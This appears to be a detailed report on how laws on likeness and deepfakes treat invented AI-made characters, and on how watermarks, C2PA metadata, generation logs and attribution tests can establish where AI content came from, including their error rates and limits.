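In the United States, the oldest protection is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a matter of state law and cites a study that found 35 states recognised it by 2020. A person who sues typically has to show that someone used their identity without consent and for commercial advantage, and that the use caused harm. New York's statute covers a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice. California's covers only knowing use and awards the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits from the use.

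The shop did not set out to use anybody's identity, so the knowledge requirement should protect it from a claim under California's statute, at least until the stranger complains. California also recognises a broader common-law claim, and the shop can't count on the same protection against that.

Courts have sometimes ruled that an advert used a person's identity even though it did not show their face. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advert that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. A face matcher would not have matched the robot to White. But the advert plainly alluded to her, so the case is a poor guide to accidental resemblance. In response to the case, one judge, Alex Kozinski, warned that the right of publicity had grown too broad.

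The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give people a national right to control the use of their digital replicas. The bill defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", and an individual as a human being, living or dead. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee rewrote the text but kept both definitions. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It is still not law.

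The definition does not require the maker to have intended the likeness, so the shop's character could be a digital replica by accident if she looked enough like the stranger. Under the version that senators introduced in May, though, the shop would be liable only if it knew that it was using an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Telling viewers that the replica is AI-made would not be a defence under that version.

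The federal law already in force is much narrower. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures of an "identifiable individual" without consent. The individual must appear in the picture, and their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, must be displayed. An AI-made picture counts only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of that individual. If the individual is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm.

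The shoe advert isn't intimate, so the Act doesn't apply to it. An intimate picture of an invented woman would also fall outside the Act unless she looked almost exactly like someone real. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that the publisher acted knowingly. The Act doesn't define "knowingly", so it is unclear whether a publisher who had never heard of the real woman could be guilty.

Denmark has proposed a broader right as part of its copyright law. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), one part of the proposal would protect people in general against realistic digital imitations of personal characteristics, including appearance and voice, and the other would protect performers. Both parts would require consent. The proposed starting date was 1 July 2026, but a month earlier *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European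 Commission's IP Helpdesk, still described the proposal as a draft.

Cyprus has gone further. In March 2026 its parliament adopted a right against deepfake imitations of a person's physical characteristics, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Both countries' rules are about imitation, which normally implies that the maker copied an original. The shop could argue that it had imitated nobody, but a court that looked only at the finished picture might disagree.

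### New York's synthetic performers

New York has a law specifically about performers who do not exist. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* describes New York as the only state with such a law, although a similar bill is pending in California.

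An advertiser who knows that an advert contains a synthetic performer must disclose the performer conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild points out that the duty doesn't depend on whether the advert misleads anyone. The shoe shop must therefore label its advert even if every viewer can see that the woman is AI-made.

The law avoids the detection problem by relying on what the advertiser knows. The shop made the woman itself, so it doesn't need a test to know she is invented. If it had bought the footage from an agency that didn't disclose its use of AI, it would lack actual knowledge and have no duty to disclose. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that only run the advert also have no duty under this law.

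The law exempts audio adverts and adverts in which AI only translates a human performer's speech. It also exempts adverts for films, video games and other expressive works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. A film-maker who builds a short film around an invented character in Flow could therefore advertise the film in New York without a label.

If the woman in the shoe advert happens to look enough like a famous actress that viewers would recognise her as that actress, she is not a synthetic performer under the definition. The shop then has no duty to label her, but it may be liable under the right of publicity. If she only resembles the stranger who complained, and the stranger has never performed, she still fits the definition on a literal reading. The shop must then label her and may also have to answer the stranger's claim, because the law leaves people's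 other rights unchanged.

### Labels in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two duties that affect invented characters. Companies that provide generators must give the output a machine-readable mark showing that it is AI-made, whoever it depicts. Businesses and other professional users who publish a deep fake must tell viewers that it is artificial, although the duty is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Under the Act as adopted, both duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the mark.

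The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. If "existing persons" means particular people, an invented woman against a blank background is not a deep fake. If it means people in general, nearly every realistic character is one. The narrower reading seems more natural, since the broader one would make the word "existing" nearly redundant. But even on the narrower reading, a video of the same woman outside the Louvre could be a deep fake, because the Louvre is an existing place.

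The definition also doesn't mention intention. A character who happens to look like a real person could therefore need a visible label that her creator had no reason to think of. The mistake is fairly minor if the creator can fix it by adding the label. Under a likeness law, the creator might have to withdraw the character altogether.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI-made text, pictures, audio and video whether or not they show a real person. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata, and visible or audible labels on content that could confuse the public, including realistic faces. Platforms must check for these labels when users upload files. If a platform finds no metadata label and the user declares nothing, but the file shows other traces of AI generation, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content. Because this duty relies on detection,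 platforms can wrongly mark real photographs. New York's rule avoids this problem by relying on the advertiser's knowledge.

The table shows how each existing or proposed rule would treat the shoe shop's character if the shop published the advert in that rule's jurisdiction.

| Rule | Status | If she resembles nobody in particular | If she resembles a real person by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US right of publicity | In force in most states | No claim | Possible claim, but California's statute requires knowing use |
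| NO FAKES Act | Bill | Not a replica | Possibly a replica, but the shop must know |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Does not apply | Applies only to intimate pictures |
| Danish proposal | Draft in June 2026 | No claim | Depends on what counts as imitation |
| Cypriot law | Adopted in March 2026 | No claim | Depends on what counts as imitation |
| New York's advertising law | In force since June 2026 | Label required | Label required unless she is recognisable as a real performer |
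| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Original starting date August 2026 | Machine-readable mark, probably no visible label for her face | Machine-readable mark and probably a visible label |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Labels required | Labels required |

### Why hosts may remove too much

A platform that receives a complaint has to judge whether a picture shows the complainant, somebody else or nobody. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes wrongly leaving a picture up much riskier for the platform than wrongly removing it. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a complaints process for intimate pictures, and they must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply. Platforms that remove a picture in good faith because it appeared unlawful are not liable for the removal, even if the picture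 turns out to be lawful.

A valid removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a brief statement that the complainant believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. The Act doesn't require proof that the complainant is the person in the picture, and it gives the uploader no procedure for objecting. A cautious platform will therefore remove an AI-made nude whenever it is unsure whether the picture shows a real person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposed the Act before it passed, partly because the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check whether a request is justified.

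Leaning towards removal is easy to defend for intimate pictures, because missing a deepfake usually does far more harm than removing a picture of an invented character. It is harder to defend for ordinary pictures, which the NO FAKES Act would cover. Under the version introduced in May, a platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules but left an unauthorised replica online could owe at least $25,000. A platform that made no such effort could owe up to $750,000 per work.

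Suppose a platform gains $50 from hosting a video and loses $25,000 for every replica it wrongly leaves online after a complaint. Removing the video then costs less than keeping it whenever the chance that it shows the complainant is above 0.2%. At a chance of 1%, for instance, leaving the video up has an expected cost of $250, so a platform minimizing its costs would remove 99 invented characters to avoid missing one replica.

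The bill guards against this by making a platform with a registered agent for complaints liable only for actual damages if it had an objectively reasonable belief that the material was not a replica. That should protect the platform when the complainant looks nothing like the character. It helps less when the resemblance is close, which is when the creator of an invented character most needs the platform's support. To keep the video up, the platform would have to examine it and be ready to defend its judgment in court, while removing it would take a few seconds.

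The uploader could respond with a counter-notice. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, presents this as a protection for free speech. But the uploader would have to accept the jurisdiction of an American court and provide a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, while the complainant could sign electronically. The platform could then choose whether to restore the video, but it would have to wait at least 14 days, by which time the shoe shop's sale might be over.

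The bill would also impose a penalty of at least $25,000 for each false notice if the complainant knowingly misrepresented the facts or failed to consider them in good faith. This should deter people who invent claims to silence a critic, but not the stranger in the example, who sincerely believes the shop copied her face.

### Evidence on over-blocking

The legal texts make these incentives clear, but it is much less certain whether they explain what companies do. Some evidence suggests that liability encourages filtering. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Is This Real?*, says companies using generative AI may need guardrails on both prompts and output to reduce the legal risk of impersonating people. Google's staff also cited legal compliance in defending the company's regional limits on pictures of people.

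But those limits apply in the UK, where performers have no direct legal protection against digital replicas, according to media lawyer John Enser (quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026). If he is right, a British replica law can't be the reason for the block. Privacy law is a more likely explanation, since the UK, Switzerland and the EU all have strict rules on personal data.

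American law on replicas is also a weak explanation for Flow's refusals of "prominent people". The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate pictures, and the NO FAKES Act has not passed. Even if it did, the May version would not cover the makers of general-purpose generators, because it targets products designed, marketed or mainly useful for making unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. Rijo describes a similar limit in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has been in force since July 2024 and applies to distributors of technology whose primary purpose is copying an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission.

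The removal rules don't require face matching either. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of a reported picture. The May version of the NO FAKES Act would require some platforms to remove later uploads that match a reported work's digital fingerprint, a code so specific that it should almost never match a different file. Neither method would catch a new character who resembles the person in a reported picture. Under the May version, platforms would also have no general duty to monitor for replicas.

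A company that refuses every face resembling a celebrity is therefore doing more than these rules require. It may fear a right-of-publicity lawsuit, but it may also want to avoid the kind of bad publicity that led Meta to withdraw Muse Image's Instagram feature. Meta's decision to launch the feature suggests that legal risk does not always make companies too cautious. YouTube also rejects some removal requests, although granting them all would be simpler.

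A better test would compare how often the same filter refuses the same invented characters before and after a new law takes effect. Companies could run this test, but unless they publish their refusal rates, outsiders can't separate the effect of a law from that of a bad matcher.

### The case for stronger rights

Supporters of new likeness rights argue that current law leaves too many people without a remedy. In November 2026, the British actors' union Equity sent an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. More than 6,000 people signed it, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, as Bryant (2026) reports in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*. The signatories ask for "personality rights" to protect the arts, reduce online abuse and defend democracy.

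According to Inquisitr, the planned rights would cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, and everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. The signatories say that replicas have already damaged performers' livelihoods, and also cite sexualised videos of women and deepfakes of politicians.

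The letter's claim that no protections exist is overstated, because British law already bans making or sharing fake intimate images without permission. But Enser's account supports the narrower complaint about performers. He says someone who deepfakes an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's intellectual property rights, but those rights may belong to a film studio. The actor could then have no claim over a copy of their own voice.

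American supporters of the NO FAKES Act make a similar argument about people who aren't famous. *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, a statement from the recording industry's trade body, RIAA, says the Act would protect every American, not just celebrities. The schoolteacher whose face is in no company's gallery could demand that a platform remove a deepfake of her, but the law would not help her find it.

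People also disagree about what kind of right this should be. In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) accept that Denmark's proposal is well meant but call it "fundamentally flawed" in both concept and purpose. Copyright normally protects works that people create, and a face is not a work. Their objection is to the legal form of the protection, so someone can agree with them and still want the law to protect people from deepfakes.

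Equity's list of protected features would make accidental resemblance more common. Many people share a way of walking or a habit of speech, so an invented character is more likely to match someone's mannerisms than their face. A British law could limit this problem by requiring knowing use, as California does. A victim would then have to prove what the creator knew, but the creator or the company that runs the generator usually holds the best evidence, such as the prompt and any uploaded photograph. The government says it will begin a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year.

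## Watermarks, signed metadata and generation logs

A company can record that a text or picture came from its AI system. It can hide a watermark in the words or pixels, attach signed metadata to the file, or add an entry to its own log. A teacher or picture editor could then look for evidence of origin instead of asking a chatbot to judge by appearance.

### The green-list watermark

People copy text without the file it came in, so a lasting mark has to be in the words themselves. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), a survey of the methods, separates stamps that software adds outside the model's computations from marks that arise as the model writes. A well-known example of the latter is the green list. Before each token, the software does the following:

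1. It combines a secret key with the previous token to get a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to sort the model's whole vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. It makes every green token slightly more likely, and the model then picks a token as usual.

The lists change from token to token, so no word is always green. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens. This requires neither the model nor the prompt, whereas the perplexity tests described earlier failed without the prompt.

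A person who doesn't know the lists will land on green tokens at a rate of about γ. The test measures how far a text departs from that rate, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a 200-token text contains 80 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1, so z is 30 / 6.1 ≈ 4.9. Human writing would reach that count by luck about once in 450,000 texts.

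Watermarking largely avoids the problem Garland found with diverse student populations. A student who writes like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to use green tokens, because the key determines which tokens are green. The watermark increases the total variation distance between human and AI text, but only for someone who has the key. However, a student who quotes watermarked text also copies its watermark, and a detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

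The method works badly when the model has little choice of words. After "The capital of France is", a model will almost certainly write "Paris", whether the word is green or red. Computer code and mathematics contain many such passages.

Editing also destroys a larger share of the evidence than the share of words changed. Suppose the detector flags 200-token texts with at least 65 green tokens, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. If the model averages 40% green tokens, the detector catches about 99% of its texts. An editor then replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. Each replacement also spoils the evidence from the next token, because that token's green list depended on the one replaced. About 56% of the evidence survives (0.75²), and the detection rate falls to about 64%. If each list depended on the previous four tokens, 24% of the evidence would survive, and the detector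 would catch about one text in eight.

A designer might still choose the four-token version because it makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out from a large sample of marked text, which could let them forge the mark. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) includes resistance to learning and forgery among its criteria for judging text watermarks.

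### Tournament sampling

The green list distorts the model's probabilities slightly. Google's SynthID-Text, which *Text Watermarking* (2026) traces to an October 2024 article in *Nature*, avoids this on average by holding a knockout tournament for each token. A three-round version would work like this:

1. The model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times.
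2. The secret key and the last few tokens give every word in the vocabulary three random scores, each 0 or 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher first score wins, with a coin toss to settle ties. The four winners compete on their second scores, and the last two on their third. The overall winner goes into the text.

A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

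The size of the difference depends on how uncertain the model was. Suppose it gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each, and the tournament has one round. If only "big" has a score of 1, it wins unless both candidates are "large", so its probability rises to 0.75. The opposite scores are equally likely, so over many keys each word still appears half the time. The winner's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the model had given "big" a probability of 0.99, the average would rise only to 0.505.

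*Text Watermarking* points out that a company only needs to keep the random generator's seed secret. Google could therefore open-source its text watermarking method while using it in Gemini, as InfoQ (2026) reports.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Anthropic's watermark for Claude builds on SynthID, Google's method, which he traces to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. In Aaronson's scheme, a key produces a random number for each possible token. The software adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. With the right kind of random numbers, each token keeps its original probability on average. But the key and the preceding text determine the next token, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time.

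### textGrain and its error rates

OpenAI designed its text watermark, textGrain, to preserve more variety. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains how it works. The software sorts the vocabulary into blocks and prepares several altered versions of the model's probabilities, each favouring different blocks. The versions average out to the original probabilities. Numbers derived from the key select one version, and the model draws its next token from it at random. A setting called the entropy budget limits how much the choice of token can depend on the key.

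OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026, and its test results are unusually specific. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company set a target false positive rate of 1% and found the following:

| Text | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
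| Mathematics | "substantially lower" |
| After changes to 25% of the words | 17% |

If every token carried the same amount of independent evidence, doubling the length would have raised the 80% to about 98%. The smaller rise suggests that some passages can carry much less of the watermark than others. The steep fall after editing probably has a similar cause to the one in the green-list example, since textGrain's random numbers also depend on the preceding text.

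Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that heavy editing can make textGrain undetectable more easily than Aaronson's scheme. In their model, a share of about n^(−p) of a text's n tokens still carries the watermark after editing, and the chance that the model would choose a token other than the most likely one is about n^(−q). As n grows, a detector can find textGrain only if p + q < 1/2, at least in the basic version with a fixed number of altered probabilities. For Aaronson's scheme, 2p + q < 1 is enough.

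For example, in a million tokens of very predictable text, where the model's most likely token has a 99% chance each time, q is 1/3. Detecting textGrain then requires p below 1/6, so about 10% of the tokens must keep their mark. For Aaronson's scheme, p can be as high as 1/3, so 1% is enough. If the text is unpredictable (q = 0), the two limits are the same. These limits are for very long texts, so they can't be used to predict the detection rate for an essay.

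A scheme can avoid this disadvantage without giving up variety. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a simple one that preserves the same amount of randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. They also showed that OpenAI's detector, which adds up the evidence from all the tokens, reaches the limit of detection for the basic version. More altered versions would make detection possible in harder cases, but only with a different test.

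Anthropic had not published false positive or false negative rates for Claude's watermark when The Next Web (2026) reported on it in August. The company says a light edit will probably leave the watermark intact, but CREATe reports that a developer has released a tool that supposedly removes it. People who make no effort to hide their use of Claude are therefore the most likely to be caught.

Neither company's text mark identifies the user. Claude's contains no customer identity or prompt, according to InfoQ, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. This protects privacy, but a teacher who found a mark in an essay would not know who requested the text or what prompt they used.

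### SynthID in pictures

A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a short text, because software can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's system as an encoder that adds a signal and a matching decoder that recovers it. Developers commonly train two such neural networks together and damage the pictures before decoding, such as by cropping or compressing them. The encoder then learns to spread the signal so that it survives these changes.

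Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. This is a design goal, given without detection or false positive rates for each kind of change. The re-processing in Salamon and colleagues' Gemini experiment disrupted the watermark, so a picture can lose its watermark and still look much the same.

More than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID marks, according to Google (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). At this scale, a public checker needs a much lower false positive rate than the 1% that researchers often use. If people checked ten million real photographs a day, a 1% rate would wrongly label 100,000 of them as AI-generated.

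Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site checks pictures, video and audio. It can read marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, is not on the list, so the site would probably miss the British user's characters.

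Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes uploaded files once the result is ready but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours, and that it bars bulk queries. Barring bulk queries improves security, because anyone who could check unlimited copies of a picture could keep changing it until the watermark disappeared.

### What a C2PA signature proves

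A watermark usually carries little information beyond its own presence. Signed metadata can describe how software made and edited a file. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and products often present it to users as "Content Credentials". The record attached to a file is called a manifest, and it has four main parts:

| Part | What it contains |
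|---|---|
| Assertions | Statements about the file, such as that a generative model created it, what edits followed and which source files went into it |
| Content hash | A short code calculated from the file's data, which changes if the data does |
| Claim | A list that ties the assertions together and names the software that produced the manifest |
| Signature | A code calculated from the claim with the signer's private key, plus a certificate that identifies the signer |

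The signer is usually the company behind the software or camera, not the person using it. To check a manifest, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list. When a second program edits the file, it can add its own manifest and keep the earlier one as part of the file's history.

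A valid signature on a manifest proves that someone with the signer's private key approved its statements, and that nobody has changed them or the protected data since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. If a C2PA camera photographs a screen showing an AI-made portrait, the manifest can truthfully record that a camera took the picture, and a careless viewer could take this as proof that the person exists.

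OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, gives a sample result for a picture. The C2PA check returns the issuer (OpenAI OpCo, LLC), the model (gpt-image), the time of generation and the verdict "trusted", but the SynthID check finds no mark. A program that required both signals would miss this picture, even though its signed metadata is intact.

Metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can remove or break it. The company began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 pictures in 2024 and added SynthID to its pictures in May 2026, so that a signal might survive if the metadata is lost. The combination works best if the two fail for different reasons. For example, if 40% of reposted pictures kept their metadata, 80% kept their watermark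 and the losses were independent, 88% would keep at least one. Heavy processing can destroy both, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Anthropic made a similar commitment for files that Claude produces. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the company as promising digitally signed metadata "where supported", along with watermarks in the text, for models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026.

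### Searching a provider's past outputs

A company can also keep copies or descriptions of what its system has produced, and search them when a suspicious item appears. OpenAI did this for Sora. It said its internal reverse-image and audio search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", and that they built on similar systems for Sora 1 and ChatGPT's images. It gave no detection or false positive rates and did not explain how the tools worked.

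When the generator makes a picture, reverse-image search software generally turns it into a compact fingerprint and stores the fingerprint with the time of generation. For a video, it can do the same with selected frames. When someone submits a suspicious picture, the software calculates its fingerprint and looks for the closest stored ones. If one is close enough, a slower comparison or a person can confirm the match.

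Searching the log requires fingerprints that change only a little when someone compresses or resizes the picture. The hash in a C2PA manifest wouldn't work because it changes completely when a single pixel does. The more change the search tolerates, the more likely it is to find a false match, and the risk also grows with the size of the log, as it does with the size of a gallery in face recognition.

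If a log held fingerprints of a billion pictures, each made of 64 random binary digits, and a search accepted up to four differences, an unrelated picture would have about a 0.004% chance of a false match. Accepting up to eight differences would raise the chance to about 24%. Longer fingerprints greatly reduce this problem. False matches are more likely with real pictures than with random digits, however, because two portraits with the same pose and background may have similar fingerprints even if they show different people.

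Users can't strip a log from a file, because the company stores it separately. If the company has kept the original pictures, it can switch to a better fingerprint later. The log can also hold details that would not fit in a watermark. But only the company can search it, so outsiders must trust its answer. The log covers only that company's output, and nobody keeps a central log for models that people run on their own computers.

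A log also stores what customers made, possibly for years. A short storage period is better for privacy, but a deepfake may appear after the company has deleted its log entry. A product can also close while its output is still circulating. Now that Sora has closed, people trying to trace its videos depend on OpenAI to keep the search tools and the stored data.

### Testing a picture against a generator's own code

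A company can sometimes test whether its generator made a picture even if the picture has no watermark, metadata or log entry. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (Zhao, Kerner and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test for generators that build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence.

These generators have a codebook, which is a fixed set of number lists. To make a picture, the generator chooses a sequence of codebook entries, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The test uses a neural network trained to reverse the decoder. The network turns the picture being checked back into number lists, and the test measures how far each list is from the nearest codebook entry.

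If the codebook contained only whole numbers, a picture from the generator might come back as 2.98, 7.01 and 4.02, all very close to entries. A photograph might come back as 3.41, 6.77 and 4.56, which are farther from entries because the photograph wasn't built from the codebook. The test also measures how much the picture changes when the software encodes and decodes it again, adjusted for the picture's complexity. The generator's own pictures should change little.

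Zhao and colleagues tested six open generators, comparing 1,000 pictures from each with 1,000 from each of several other sources, including three collections of photographs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected more than 99% of a generator's own pictures in nearly every comparison. The lowest result was 85.6%, for the generator Infinity against one of the photograph collections.

The trained reversal matters a great deal. For a generator called RAR, the same test with the generator's original encoder caught only 6.2% of its pictures when the others were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. With the trained network, it caught all of them. The researchers then processed the pictures and used only the codebook measure, which was the most robust:

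| Change to the picture | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected after training on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 60.4% | 87.8% |
| Blur | 74.9% | 80.5% |
| JPEG compression | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Stronger contrast | 45.7% | 91.1% |
| Reduced to half size | 88.5% | 98.4% |

This test comes closest, of everything examined so far, to a picture generator recognising its own work. It uses the generator's own internal code and can also rule out pictures from other generators, whereas the chat models in the portrait experiments looked for signs of AI in general. The test requires access to the encoder, decoder and codebook, so outsiders can run it on open models but only the company could run it on a closed one. It would also need adapting for generators without a codebook.

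Zhao and colleagues argue that the 1% false positive rate makes the risk of false accusations very low, but that risk depends on how many real photographs someone checks. Because the detection rates were nearly perfect, a stricter threshold might still catch most of the generator's pictures, at least before anyone processes them.

### Attribution to a family of generators

An investigator without access to a generator's internals can try to recognise the traces it typically leaves in its output. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with sets of pictures, each from a single source. Because many image generators are modified versions of a few base models, they also tried to identify which base model's family each set came from.

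The method uses an existing AI-image detector to turn each picture in a set into a list of numbers. It keeps the combinations of numbers that best separate known generators and averages them over the set. This average is the set's fingerprint, which the method compares with the stored fingerprints of known generators. If none is close enough, it flags the set as coming from an unknown generator.

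With sets of eight pictures, the method separated 29 unknown models from 12 known ones with an AUROC of 0.89, averaged over ten kinds of processing. With a single picture, the AUROC was only 0.63. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the method flagged 66% of the sets from unknown models, and the actual false-alarm rate was 2%. A false alarm here means calling a known generator unknown, so these figures do not measure how often the method would mistake a photograph for AI output.

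The researchers adjusted the method using other AI-made pictures that had been compressed or resized in the same way as the test set. When they used unprocessed pictures instead, the false-alarm rate rose to 35%. An investigator would therefore need to know roughly how a platform processed the pictures, or run some known AI pictures through the same platform.

Lightly modified models usually kept the family fingerprint. In one experiment with sets of 16 pictures, the method matched 551 of 576 sets from such models and mixtures to the right base model. It matched 1 of 360 sets from models heavily retrained towards a style such as anime. Replacing only the decoder of one Stable Diffusion model with that of a later version made the method attribute all 24 sets to the later version.

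These results are useful to an investigator who has found an account with dozens of fake portraits, but much less useful to someone with one profile picture. The method also assumes every picture in a set has the same source. When two of the eight pictures came from another generator, the false-alarm rate rose to about 26%.

### Whether the label reaches the viewer

A mark helps an ordinary viewer only if the generator adds it, the file keeps it during posting, the platform reads it, and the platform shows a label. If each of these four steps worked 90% of the time, about 66% of AI-made pictures would reach viewers with a label. OpenAI likewise says its metadata is useful only if it survives beyond the first platform.

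To find out where labels disappear, an auditor would have to upload marked files, download the posted copies and look at what other users see. Inspecting only the downloaded copies would give the wrong result if a platform showed a label after reading the metadata and then removing it from the file, or if it kept the metadata but showed no label.

Users can also run a check themselves, but what they can check depends on the company and the type of content:

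| Company | Marks it adds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in pictures, video, audio and Gemini's text | Anyone, for pictures, video and audio |
| OpenAI | C2PA and SynthID in pictures, SynthID in audio, textGrain in some text | Anyone, for pictures and audio; approved researchers and expert organisations, for text |
| Anthropic | Watermark in text from newer Claude models, signed metadata in files where supported | Approved organisations, for text |

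When Chomnalez and Marchl asked Google in January 2026 why Gemini had missed the Sora videos, a spokesperson said the company had announced verification only for content from its own AI. In the same report, Gemini had a perfect score on Google's own pictures, but from only five tests, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 48%. The SynthID Detector website has since begun checking for other companies' marks as well.

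OpenAI's separate checking page looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID marks in pictures, audio files and PDFs, but only for signals OpenAI associates with its own tools. Since July 2026, programmers have also been able to build the check into their own products, so a platform could check uploads automatically instead of relying on users to become suspicious.

OpenAI has been more cautious with text. It is adding the textGrain watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, where labelling duties apply, and its developer customers worldwide can turn it on. The watermark is not a global default, so a ChatGPT essay written in Texas may not have one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

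### Missing marks

When a checker finds no AI watermark, the image may be a real photograph or a fake. The fake's generator may never have added a watermark, the person who made the fake may have removed it, or a messaging app may have damaged it. The watermark may also be intact but belong to a company that the checker doesn't cover. OpenAI's page therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

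Finding no mark on a picture is better evidence that it is real when more fakes still carry a readable mark. Suppose half of the pictures that a newsroom checks are AI-made, and real ones never trigger the checker. If 95% of the fakes still had a mark, a picture with no detected mark would have about a 5% chance of being fake. If only 10% did, the chance would be about 47%, barely below the 50% chance before the check. The lower rate may be more realistic for pictures meant to deceive, since their makers have the strongest reason to remove marks or choose a generator that adds none.

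### Forged and misleading marks

A positive result is much stronger evidence. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. But Google's website checks for content created or edited with AI, and OpenAI says its signals can mean that its tools generated a file or merely exported it. A real photograph could therefore carry a genuine mark because its owner used an AI tool to brighten the sky.

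Someone could exploit this to discredit a real photograph, such as one of a soldier beating a prisoner, by circulating a copy with an AI mark. They could forge the mark or pass the photograph through a tool that adds one. Anyone who checked the copy would get a positive result, and the soldier's defenders could call the event an invention. The photographer could produce the unmarked original, but that would not settle the matter, because a missing mark doesn't prove that a photograph is real.

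Signed metadata is harder to forge than a watermark, because a forger needs a trusted signing key. It also gives the photographer a possible defence. If the camera signed the original, the photo's manifest may show when the camera took it. Even without a camera signature, the photographer can look for a copy posted online before the generation time recorded in the marked version's metadata or the company's log.

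## What a record would need to protect real people and clear invented ones

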